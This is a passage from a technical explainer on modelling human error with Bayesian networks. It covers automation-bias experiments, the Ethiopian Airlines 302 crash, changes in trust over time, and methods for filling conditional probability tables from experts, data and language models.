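
Converting the 7% requires the number of images on which the AI was on the wrong side of 25%. The summary figures do not give this number, but it is at least two and probably no more than ten. Each image accounts for 28 assessments, so one image could not produce 38 such changes, and the AI was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images.

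| Images on which the AI was on the wrong side | Correct judgements lost, as a share of assessments with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 10 | 14% |

The rate is therefore at least about twice the published one and may be many times higher. The chance that an expert gives up a correct judgement is higher still, because these denominators include experts who were initially wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary variation between two attempts.

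The experts gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about one half is reasonable if the advice is independent. Here the experts and the AI judged the same image, so a poor stain could mislead both. Averaging two equally good estimates reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With AI support, the experts' confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Correlation neglect, which means treating correlated estimates as independent, would produce such a rise. So would a justified belief that the AI helped, and the experts' estimates did move closer to the truth on average.

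The experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently recognise some bad advice, which an analyst could represent by splitting the AI's "wrong" state into "wrong but plausible" and "obviously wrong". However, part of the difference in weight may come from taking a second look, which would move an estimate towards the truth, and so towards good advice, without any influence from the AI.

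Half of the assessments had a ten-second limit. The experts lost 19 correct judgements in each condition, but their average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. They also relied on the AI more under time pressure, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in average error rests on few cases, but the higher reliance supports an arrow in the network from time pressure to the operator, with the strongest effect when the AI is wrong. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

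Kahn and colleagues' results are easier to convert into conditional probabilities because they controlled how often the advice was wrong. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

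In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials with correct advice, because the researchers randomised the advice so that about half of it was wrong. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, about double the published rates.

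Even these figures can't go directly into the operator's conditional probability table. They count people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but not those who were wrong from the start and then received advice that confirmed their mistake. A rough correction can use the error rates from the practice rounds, which were 23% for cadets and 48%, close to guessing, for the public.

| | Cadets | Public |
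|---|---|---|
| Wrong without advice (practice rounds) | 23% | 48% |
| Wrong after correct advice | about 12% | about 38% |
| Wrong after wrong advice | about 31% | about 66% |

The last row adds the people who switched to the wrong answer. The middle row subtracts those who switched to the right answer, about 11% of cadets and 10% of the public if exactly half of the advice was correct. The practice rounds had no time limit and showed clear pictures, so the real error rates were probably higher. Even so, by these estimates, most of the cadets' errors after wrong advice were mistakes they would have made anyway.

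The definition also distorts the study's figure for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so this would mean that participants rejected it about 90% of the time. The counts appear to include everyone who did not switch answers, many of whom had already answered correctly. They therefore do not support the finding that aversion is far more common than automation bias.

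Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched about as often either way (11.7% against 11.4%). Neither group responded significantly differently to the AI and the human analyst. A network for trained users could therefore include an arrow from the system's stated reliability to the operator. It is less certain that military training caused the cadets' advantage, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task, although practice scores did not predict automation bias in the adjusted analysis.

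Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision support systems made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. Among the endoscopists, wrong advice raised the error rate from 48% to 65%, a relative increase of 34%. But for a task on which people rarely fail, a similar relative increase would be tiny in absolute terms, and a multiplier taken from hard diagnostic cases may not apply.

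### A simulated formaldehyde plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant, a task closer to running a real plant than judging pictures is. The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group worked without extra support. The second had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had an AI that recommended actions. The analysis covers 87 participants.

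Each person faced three scenarios, all of which began with a failure of equipment or conventional automation that left the operator to step in:

- In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so the operator also had to reduce the pump's power to keep the pressure from falling too far.
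- In the third, a fault in the heat recovery section threatened to overheat the reactor. The operator had to keep it stable until the 18th minute, while a colleague in the field made the repair, and faced a flood of alarms.

From the results, Amazu and colleagues built a Bayesian network that gives these probabilities of success:

| Support | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
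| none | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| filtered alarms | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

Filtering the alarms more than doubled the chance of success in the hardest scenario, and no other step between neighbouring groups changed the error rate significantly. The apparent drop in success from 0.52 to 0.31 as the support grew could be chance, but the AI gave no measurable protection against failure in that scenario. The study also fitted a logistic regression, in which success in the third scenario rises steadily from 0.31 to 0.45 across the four groups. The regression codes the support level as a number from one to four, so it cannot represent a benefit that peaks at the second level.

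*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who had only the on-screen procedures. The AI group took manual control faster in the first two scenarios, after an average of 107 seconds instead of 276 in the first and 63 seconds instead of 267 in the second. The difference in the third scenario was not significant.

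The AI had a small effect on workload. The two groups did not differ in their overall scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, although the AI group reported less frustration. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, measured the bodily responses of 41 participants. With the AI, participants' pupils were 5% to 9% smaller during critical alarms, a sign of lower mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

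The AI group scored lower on situation awareness when the researchers interrupted the scenarios to ask about the state of the plant and what would happen next. But on a questionnaire after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same. Operators who do not notice that they have lost track of the plant have no reason to check more carefully. The experiment measured this loss within a few scenarios, so it did not measure how skills fade over years.

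The experiment did not test what happens when the AI's advice is persistently wrong, so these results do not cover that case. But the AI's first answers were not always right. In the second scenario, it first identified the control valve as the cause and found the failed nitrogen supply only when it checked again ten seconds later. In the third, it first recommended a manual adjustment that did not solve the problem, then told the operator to call the supervisor. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe these corrections as part of the system's normal operation and did not measure how the operators responded to them. The success rates therefore belong in the "AI right" column of the operator's table. The loss of situation awareness is a reason to expect worse results in the "AI wrong" column, but the study did not measure how much worse.

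The AI itself used a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions and their costs. It looked for faults by checking whether observations conflicted. For example, automatic control being on and nitrogen flow being low were less likely together than their separate probabilities suggested. The program then tested possible faults to see which one removed the conflict. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good actions), suggested an exact setting. The system used that setting only if it fell within the range the network recommended. A plant would need an equally explicit rule for conflicts between the AI and the operator.

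### Predicting errors from operator logs

Amazu and colleagues also asked whether the plant's ordinary records could be used to tell when an operator was about to fail, without wearable sensors. They used measures such as the number of alarms, the number the operator acknowledged, the displays opened and the response time. Their network predicts whether the operator made an error, and the scenario has arrows to most of the other measures.

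The network classified 89.5% of cases correctly. A program that always predicted success would have been right 72% of the time, so the network improved on it by about 17.5 percentage points. The network found 78% of the errors and raised a false warning in about 6% of the successes. The number of alarms was the most informative measure, followed by the scenario, and the level of support contributed almost nothing.

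The alarm count is a strong predictor of error partly because an error in the third scenario means that the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm, which the count includes. The counts also cover the whole scenario, so the network detects a failure that has already happened. To warn a supervisor in time, it would have to work with the first few minutes of data. Each person contributed three scenarios, so a random split can put one person's results in both the training and test data, which makes prediction look easier than it would be for a new operator.

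When the researchers added questionnaire answers to the regression, self-rated situation awareness and workload became important predictors and the number of alarms dropped out. This fits the idea that AI failures affect human error through workload and awareness. However, participants filled in the questionnaires after each scenario, so those who had just failed may have given lower ratings as a result.

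### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

An accident can combine most of these routes. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people on board. The automation involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional control logic that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

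Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right sensor's stayed near 15. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's displays. After the crew retracted the flaps, the same reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

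The crew recognised that the automatic trim was the problem and cut its power. But the engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They apparently turned the electric trim back on. Seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

In a Bayesian network, the left sensor is a node with arrows to MCAS, the captain's displays and the stick shaker. MCAS has arrows to the crew's workload and the time they have left, which both have arrows to the crew's node. The crew and MCAS also gave opposing commands, as at Nagoya, though here a broken sensor caused the conflict.

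The chance that pilots fail to stop MCAS depends heavily on whether the sensor has failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended MCAS command without simulating the sensor fault behind it, so the pilots did not face the stick shaker or the conflicting displays. In terms of the vessel example, Boeing measured the operator's chance of failing when the machine is wrong but the sensor works, while the aircraft's safety depended on that chance when the sensor has failed too.

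Investigators disagreed about the crew's role. Ethiopia's final report, from 2022, attributed the accident to repeated MCAS commands. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but argued that the crew's handling of the trim and engine thrust had contributed. A network can represent both findings by making the probability of crew error depend on what the automation did. A 2026 network analysis of the accident models only the crew and leaves the automation's failure modes to future work, so it cannot yet calculate this dependence.

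Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A single failed sensor can no longer trigger MCAS, but it can still disturb the displays and the stick shaker on one side, so the arrow from the sensor to the crew remains in the network.

### Trust that changes over time

An operator's trust depends on how the AI has performed, and the pair's performance depends on how much the operator trusts the AI. These dependencies form a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain, so the analyst needs a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a copy of the variables for each time step. Trust today affects whether the operator checks the AI today, and today's result affects trust tomorrow.

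The AI in the formaldehyde simulator uses the same technique for the plant itself. Its network contains ten one-minute steps. The tank's pressure in one step affects the pressure in the next, so the system can warn the operator about dangers up to ten minutes ahead. Each extra state or step slows the calculation, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that dividing the variables very finely makes the tables too large to use in practice.

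A small example with invented numbers shows what the copies add when modeling trust. An operator is either checking the AI or relying on it. If the AI is wrong, the operator misses the problem with probability 0.2 when checking and 0.7 when relying. After each correct output, a checking operator starts relying on the AI with probability 0.05. After each wrong output, a relying operator returns to checking with probability 0.8. The operator starts out checking, and each time step is one output that matters.

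| Outputs so far | Chance of missing an error, AI wrong 2% of the time | Chance of missing an error, AI wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| long run | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The operator's chance of missing an AI error nearly triples over time, although the AI has not changed. A test with new operators would therefore underestimate the risk. The better AI also makes the operator less watchful. In the long run, the AI and the operator fail together on about 1.15% of outputs with the first AI and 0.14% with the second, so a tenfold improvement in the AI reduces joint failures about eightfold. In this example the better AI is still far safer, but an analyst who kept the operator's error probabilities fixed would overstate the gain.

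An AI error also affects how the operator handles later outputs, because an operator who has just caught a mistake checks more carefully for a while. The network, which is copied for each step, represents this with an arrow from the result of one step to the operator's trust at the next. If the operator becomes so suspicious that they reject correct advice, the trust variable needs a third state, "distrusting", in which the chance of human error is high when the AI is right.

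The probabilities of moving between these states are hard to estimate. The pathologists saw 20 images with AI support, the cadets judged ten aircraft, and the plant operators worked through three scenarios. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show how trust builds over months, or how quickly it returns after a failure. A plant could estimate the probabilities from its own records if it logged each AI recommendation, whether the operator checked it, and whether it was right.

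## How do experts fill the conditional probability tables?

Experts estimate most of the numbers in a network's conditional probability tables (CPTs) because few plants have enough records of human error to fill them. Experiments on how often people follow wrong AI advice can supply a few rows, but they used medical images and pictures of aircraft, not control rooms.

### Reducing the number of judgements

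A yes/no node with n yes/no parents has 2ⁿ rows in its table, and each row needs one probability. Two parents give four rows, but the fifteen performance influencing factors (PIFs) in Wen's network for process plants would give 32,768. An expert who spent a minute on each row would need about 68 eight-hour days.

Intermediate nodes reduce the work for experts. The analyst might sort the fifteen factors into four groups and ask experts first how the factors in each group determine the group's state, then how the four groups affect human error.

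| Node | Parents | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| environment | 2 factors | 4 |
| equipment | 3 factors | 8 |
| staff | 5 factors | 32 |
| task | 5 factors | 32 |
| human error | 4 groups | 16 |
| total | | 92 |

Grouping assumes that once the state of a group is known, its individual factors make no further difference. This can hide interactions between groups. In the perception study by Zwirglmaier and colleagues, poor training multiplied the error probability by about 50 when the display was poor and the workload high. In the grouped network, equipment can be "poor" because of the display or because of a missing tool, and training has the same effect in both cases because they share a table row. Factors that strengthen each other's effects therefore belong in the same group.

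In *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014) grouped factors in a network for errors of commission in nuclear plants, which are wrong actions that make an accident worse. With eight factors connected directly to the outcome, the table would have 1,296 rows. They combined four factors into a node for whether the crew can check that the action is right, and two into a node that weighs the action's expected benefit against its possible damage. They report a new total of 94 rows, although the states they list imply 112.

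### Asking for a probability

The simplest method is to ask experts about one row at a time. A good question states every condition in the row and asks for a count: "Out of 100 pressure rises in which the display looks normal and the alarm stays silent, how many would the operator miss?" Vague conditions can shift the answers a lot. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated a ransomware study with language models in place of the human experts. They traced a systematic gap between the two panels to an ambiguity in the conditions of the question.

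People also make predictable mistakes with probabilities. They stay close to the first number they hear, overestimate the probability of events they remember vividly, and give ranges that are too narrow. They confuse a conditional probability with its reverse, so an expert who recalls that most errors happened under time pressure may conclude that most work under time pressure leads to errors.

Filling a table row by row introduces inconsistencies. An expert may give a lower error probability for a row with worse conditions only because an hour passed between the two answers. Fenton, Neil and Caballero, in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, report such inconsistencies even in the table for a node with two parents of five states each.

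### Testing the experts

In structured expert judgement, analysts check how good the experts are before using their answers. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance below the middle one and a 95% chance below the high one.

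These three values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Yang, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway*, give the formulas for comparing these shares, pⱼ, with the shares s ⱼ that the expert achieved on N questions:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

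calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I

An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly. The following example uses three invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
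| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 |
| C | 2, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 |

Expert B is overconfident. B's ranges should contain nine of the ten true answers, but six fall outside them. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's information score is three times A's, A gets about 150 times as much weight. The method can also drop experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold, chosen to give the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

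With only ten questions, luck has a large effect on the scores. A and C each had two true answers fall outside their ranges, but C's score is little more than a third of A's because both of C's misses were on the same side.

Yang and colleagues used the method to estimate error probabilities for railway staff in South Korea. They recruited 16 experts, more than the usual 6 to 12, because the study covered four occupations. For their nine seed questions on error probabilities, they took three answers from THERP and six from RARA, a similar method for railways. The experts' scores therefore measure how well they agree with these handbooks rather than with counted errors. An expert who is right where THERP is wrong would receive less weight. Seed questions based on error rates from simulators, or from experiments that give people wrong AI advice, would be better.

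Seed questions from the same handbook are also dependent. An expert who thinks that railway staff are generally more reliable than RARA assumes will miss several answers for one reason, but the formula treats each miss as separate evidence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction. If ten dependent questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, B's score rises from 0.0018 to 0.057, and the ratio of A's score to B's falls from about 460 to 16.

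### Combining different opinions

Once the experts have weights, the analyst can average their answers, but the order of the calculation affects the result. Suppose two equally weighted experts disagree about the vessel's alarm.

| | Monitor fails | Operator fails after a silent alarm | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.055 | 0.3 | 0.0255 |

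Multiplying the first two averages gives 0.0165, but the average of the experts' own results is 0.0255. The two differ because the expert who expects more monitor failures also expects the operator to rely on the monitor more. Averaging the tables row by row loses this connection, and here it understates the risk by about a third. An analyst can avoid this by running the network once for each expert and averaging the results.

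Group methods let experts learn from each other before the analyst combines their judgements. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), each expert first writes down a private judgement. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on the probabilities that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Experts can correct a misunderstanding or share a fact that only one of them knew, but a senior expert can also sway the group.

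The Delphi method keeps the experts anonymous to reduce this pressure. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Lorenz and Fritz note that three rounds typically take three to four months.

Neither method makes the experts' estimates independent. Five people who learned error rates from the same handbook may agree and still be wrong, just as two transmitters can fail together after the same faulty calibration.

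### Noisy-OR

Formulas can fill a whole table from a few judgements. The noisy-OR formula assumes that each cause, when present, can produce the failure by itself with a fixed probability, and that the causes work independently. The failure does not happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

In a noisy-OR model, the leak is the probability of failure when none of the listed causes is present. Suppose three causes are present, and each alone would produce failure with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Without a leak, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496. A leak of 0.02 raises it to 0.506. A node with fifteen causes needs only 16 numbers, one for each cause and one for the leak.

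The vessel's operator illustrates a limitation of noisy-OR. An expert could supply the first three rows of the operator's table, and the formula would calculate the last row.

| Situation | Operator misses, original table | Operator misses, noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| display and alarm both right | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| display right, alarm silent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| display wrong, alarm sounds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
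| display wrong, alarm silent | 0.80 | 0.63 |

With the calculated value, the probability that the monitor and the operator both fail drops from 0.0109 to 0.0092. The formula treats a wrong display and a silent alarm as separate ways to miss the pressure rise. But an operator with one working cue can often compensate for the other, so losing both is worse than the formula predicts. Fenton and colleagues note that noisy-OR ignores interactions and works only for yes/no nodes. They also cite a study in which experts gave better results when asked for noisy-OR's few numbers than for complete tables, so a simplified formula may still be more accurate than a full table of poor judgements.

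### Ranked nodes

Ranked nodes suit factors that people rate in grades, such as "very low" to "very high". Each grade represents an interval on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. With five grades, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2 and "very high" covers 0.8 to 1. The expert gives each parent a weight, and the child's expected position on the scale is the weighted average of its parents' positions. A bell curve around this position, cut off at 0 and 1, gives the probability of each grade.

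Suppose training, procedures and display quality have weights of 2, 3 and 5, and the curve has a variance of 0.001, as in an example by Fenton and colleagues. If training is very low, procedures are medium and the display is very good, the middles of these intervals are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The expected position is

(2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.62

This gives a 74% chance that working conditions are "high" and a 26% chance that they are "medium". The formula needs three weights and a variance, whereas the full table would have 125 rows with five probabilities each.

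An average lets a good factor make up for a bad one, which is not always realistic. In another example by Fenton and colleagues, software testing needs both skilled staff and enough effort, so they use a weighted minimum. The formula calculates one average for each parent, giving that parent its own weight and the others a weight of 1, and uses the lowest average as the expected position.

The experts give staff a weight of 3 and effort a weight of 1. With very poor staff and very high effort, the result is 0.3 ("low"), although the experts had put it near "very low". With very good staff and very low effort, the result is 0.5 ("medium"), although they had put it near "low". Weights of 9 and 3 would give 0.18 and 0.30, which match the experts' judgments. An analyst should calculate a few rows and show them to the experts before accepting the weights.

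The network for errors of commission uses ranked nodes with a weighted maximum for the crew's ability to check, because one bad factor alone can prevent a check. Podofillini and colleagues chose the functions and weights after studying 26 real events. The network outputs a grade, and each step up multiplies the error probability by about 3.7, so a small error in a weight can change the estimated probability severalfold. The network's predictions generally rose and fell with earlier estimates for the 26 events, but this is a weak test because the same events were used to build the network.

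### Functional interpolation

With functional interpolation, experts judge only the extreme combinations of factor states, called anchors, and the analyst fills in the rest. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, demonstrate this with four states of interface quality and three of task complexity. For each anchor, experts spread their belief over five classes of human error probability (HEP), from very low (class 1, HEP 0.0001) to very high (class 5, HEP 1). The analyst fits a bell curve to each anchor and interpolates linearly between the curves' centres and widths.

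The table gives the centres, with the four anchors in bold.

| Task complexity | Very good interface | Normal | Inadequate | Error-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very low | **1.2** | 2.4 | 3.6 | **4.8** |
| normal | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| very high | **3.5** | 3.9 | 4.3 | **4.7** |

Each class is ten times as likely as the one below it, so a centre of 3.2 corresponds to a human error probability of about 0.016. Complexity and interface quality interact in the anchors, since complexity matters a lot when the interface is very good and hardly at all when it is error-forcing.

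The method has no check on the values interpolated between the anchors. If an inadequate interface were harmless until the task became very complex, the four anchors could stay the same while several of the other rows were badly wrong. The number of anchors also doubles with each added factor. For yes/no factors, every row is an anchor, so interpolation doesn't reduce the number of judgements, and fifteen such factors would again need 32,768.

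Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, compared five ways of filling tables for human reliability, including ranked nodes and functional interpolation. They tested whether each method could represent one dominant factor, interactions between factors, and different degrees of uncertainty in different parts of the table. In one such interaction, the error probability is always high when the task is complex and time is short. Most methods handled interactions and varying uncertainty poorly. Functional interpolation did best, but the number of judgements it needs grows exponentially with the size of the model.

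An analyst can therefore use a simple formula for factors whose effects add up, and ask experts directly about the few combinations where factors strengthen each other's effects. For the vessel, the analyst would ask about the row with a wrong display and a silent alarm.

### Correcting a judgement with data

An analyst can correct any row of a table with the kind of update that Zwirglmaier and colleagues demonstrated for simulator data. A beta distribution also shows how uncertain the result is. Its two parameters, a and b, are the imagined errors and successes behind the experts' estimate, and after k errors in n real trials its average is

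(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose experts think the vessel's operator misses 30% of pressure rises when the display is right but the alarm is silent. They are about as confident as if they had watched ten such cases, so a is 3 and b is 7. The 90% range for the miss rate is then about 0.10 to 0.55. The plant then switches off the alarm in 20 simulator drills, and operators miss the pressure rise in 10 of them. The new estimate is 13 / 30 = 0.43, with a 90% range of about 0.29 to 0.58. The probability that both safeguards fail rises from 0.0109 to 0.0122.

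Drills are useful because the trainer can create the exact situation that a row describes. In normal operation, only about one pressure rise in 100 comes with a correct display and a silent alarm, so a plant with 20 pressure rises a year would need about 100 years to collect 20 cases. Each row's estimate is updated only with its own cases, so these drills provide no direct evidence about the operator's 80% miss rate with a dead sensor, which contributes more to the risk.

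### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are a detailed source on the conditions, but they cover only cases that went wrong. All 26 events behind the network for errors of commission, including Three Mile Island, involved a wrong action.

Suppose an analyst finds 26 reports of missed pressure rises, 18 of which mention time pressure, and the plants had 10,000 pressure rises in total. To estimate the effect of time pressure on misses, the analyst also needs to know how common it was across all 10,000 pressure rises.

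| | Time pressure in 1,000 cases | Time pressure in 7,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with time pressure | 1.8% | 0.26% |
| Miss rate without it | 0.09% | 0.27% |

The 26 reports are consistent with both columns, although time pressure makes a miss 20 times as likely in the first and has no effect in the second.

Reports are even more misleading about how often a person catches a problem that the machine missed. If the plant investigates only ruptures, then in every report where the alarm stayed silent, the operator also missed the problem. Anyone estimating from these reports would conclude that operators always fail after a silent alarm, although in the vessel example they fail 55% of the time. To estimate the true rate, the plant has to also record the cases in which the operator noticed the pressure without the alarm.

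### Ranges instead of single numbers

Experts may be willing to say only that a probability lies between, for example, 0.005 and 0.02. A credal network accepts such ranges and calculates the lowest and highest results they allow. Setting all inputs to their lower limits and then all to their upper limits doesn't always find these extremes.

For example, an investigator wants to know how likely it is that the vessel's sensor has failed, given that the alarm stayed silent. The probability ranges are 0.005 to 0.02 for a sensor failure, 0.005 to 0.02 for a silent alarm when the sensor works, and 0.9 to 1 for a silent alarm when the sensor has failed.

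| Inputs | Probability that the sensor has failed |
|---|---|
| all at their lower limits | 0.47 |
| all at their upper limits | 0.51 |
| lowest possible result | 0.18 |
| highest possible result | 0.80 |

The lowest result combines a reliable sensor with unreliable electronics, and the highest combines an unreliable sensor with reliable electronics. In both cases, one input is at its upper limit and another is at its lower limit. The first two rows, however, make the answer look almost certain to be near one half.

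The same problem affects decisions about remedies. Suppose the operator's miss rate is between 0.6 and 0.9 when the sensor is dead and the alarm is silent, and a separate pressure reading would lower it to between 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting the lower limits gives a benefit of 0.4, and subtracting the upper limits gives 0.5, but the benefit could be anywhere from 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) to 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2).

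If each row has its own separate range, the highest and lowest results occur when every input is at one of its limits, but the software has to find which combination of limits produces them. The vessel's three nodes have seven probabilities, which gives 128 combinations. The grouped network's 92 rows give about 5 × 10²⁷, so larger networks need more efficient searches or approximations.

Drawing the inputs at random many times, as Mott and colleagues did, is easier. It usually gives a narrower range, because high values for some inputs cancel low values for others. The narrower range is misleading if the errors run in the same direction, for example because one optimistic expert supplied every row.

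### Language models as the expert

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers have tested whether they can fill the tables. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) removed the probabilities from 80 published networks and asked eight models to estimate them. They measured the error with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

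Most of the models did better than assigning equal probabilities to every state. Asking about each state separately usually worked better than asking for the whole row. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than similar models without extended reasoning. But the models did not consistently beat the simple baselines on a network for industrial dust explosions, the test closest to process safety.

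Equal probabilities are a weak baseline for judging estimates of rare failures. If the true error probability is 0.001 and a model estimates 0.01, the divergence is 0.010 bits, compared with 0.99 bits for the baseline estimate of 0.5. By this measure the model is about a hundred times better than the baseline, even though its estimate is ten times too high. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating equal probabilities does not make a model fit for safety-critical use.

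The estimates were more useful as a starting point to refine with data. Nafar and colleagues also filled in networks for nine classification tasks, such as predicting a diagnosis. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect, for a structure that an algorithm learned from the data and for a simple one in which the outcome is the parent of every other node.

| Source of the probabilities | Learned structure | Simple structure |
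|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| ten records | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and ten records | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| all training records | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the tests on the 80 published networks, GPT-4o's estimates combined with three records gave better tables than 30 records alone. With three records, the researchers gave the estimate only as much weight as a third of one record, so it mattered mostly in rows with no data. In a safety network, those are often the rows with several failures at once, where a wrong estimate does the most damage.

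Language models were also overconfident in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked eleven models for population statistics, such as disease rates, with 95% ranges. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had median errors of 16% to 24%, while the smallest models had median errors of 78% to 93%. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the results. On one set of US health questions, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. If models underestimated failure probabilities in a similar way, a plant would look safer than it is.

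Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers, much as Cooke's method uses seed questions. The analyst compares the model's errors on these questions with the width of its ranges, then widens the new ranges accordingly. The corrected ranges contained nearly 95% of the true values. But a 95% range needs at least 19 known answers of the same kind, about twice as many as Yang and colleagues had for railway error probabilities.

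Lorenz and Fritz ran a Delphi study with panels of five language-model "experts", each given a different professional persona. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the panels used other agents' results to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and across the models they tested, the panels' stated ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases. An error of five points is small for a success rate of 50%, but it is 50 times a human error probability of 0.001. The five personas ran on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different experience.

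Cooke's method can also test language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used seed questions to weight several models and found that this improved most on simpler weights when models were reliable on some subjects but not others. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes checking such estimates against known truths as a major unsolved problem.

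### Language models and human error data

Some systems avoid asking a language model for a probability. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that reads a description of a task and suggests matching entries in IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's human error database. A human expert reviews the suggestions, and the error probability comes from the chosen entry. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model's top five suggestions included the right influencing factor 72% to 89% of the time, in tests on 11 to 59 entries per category.

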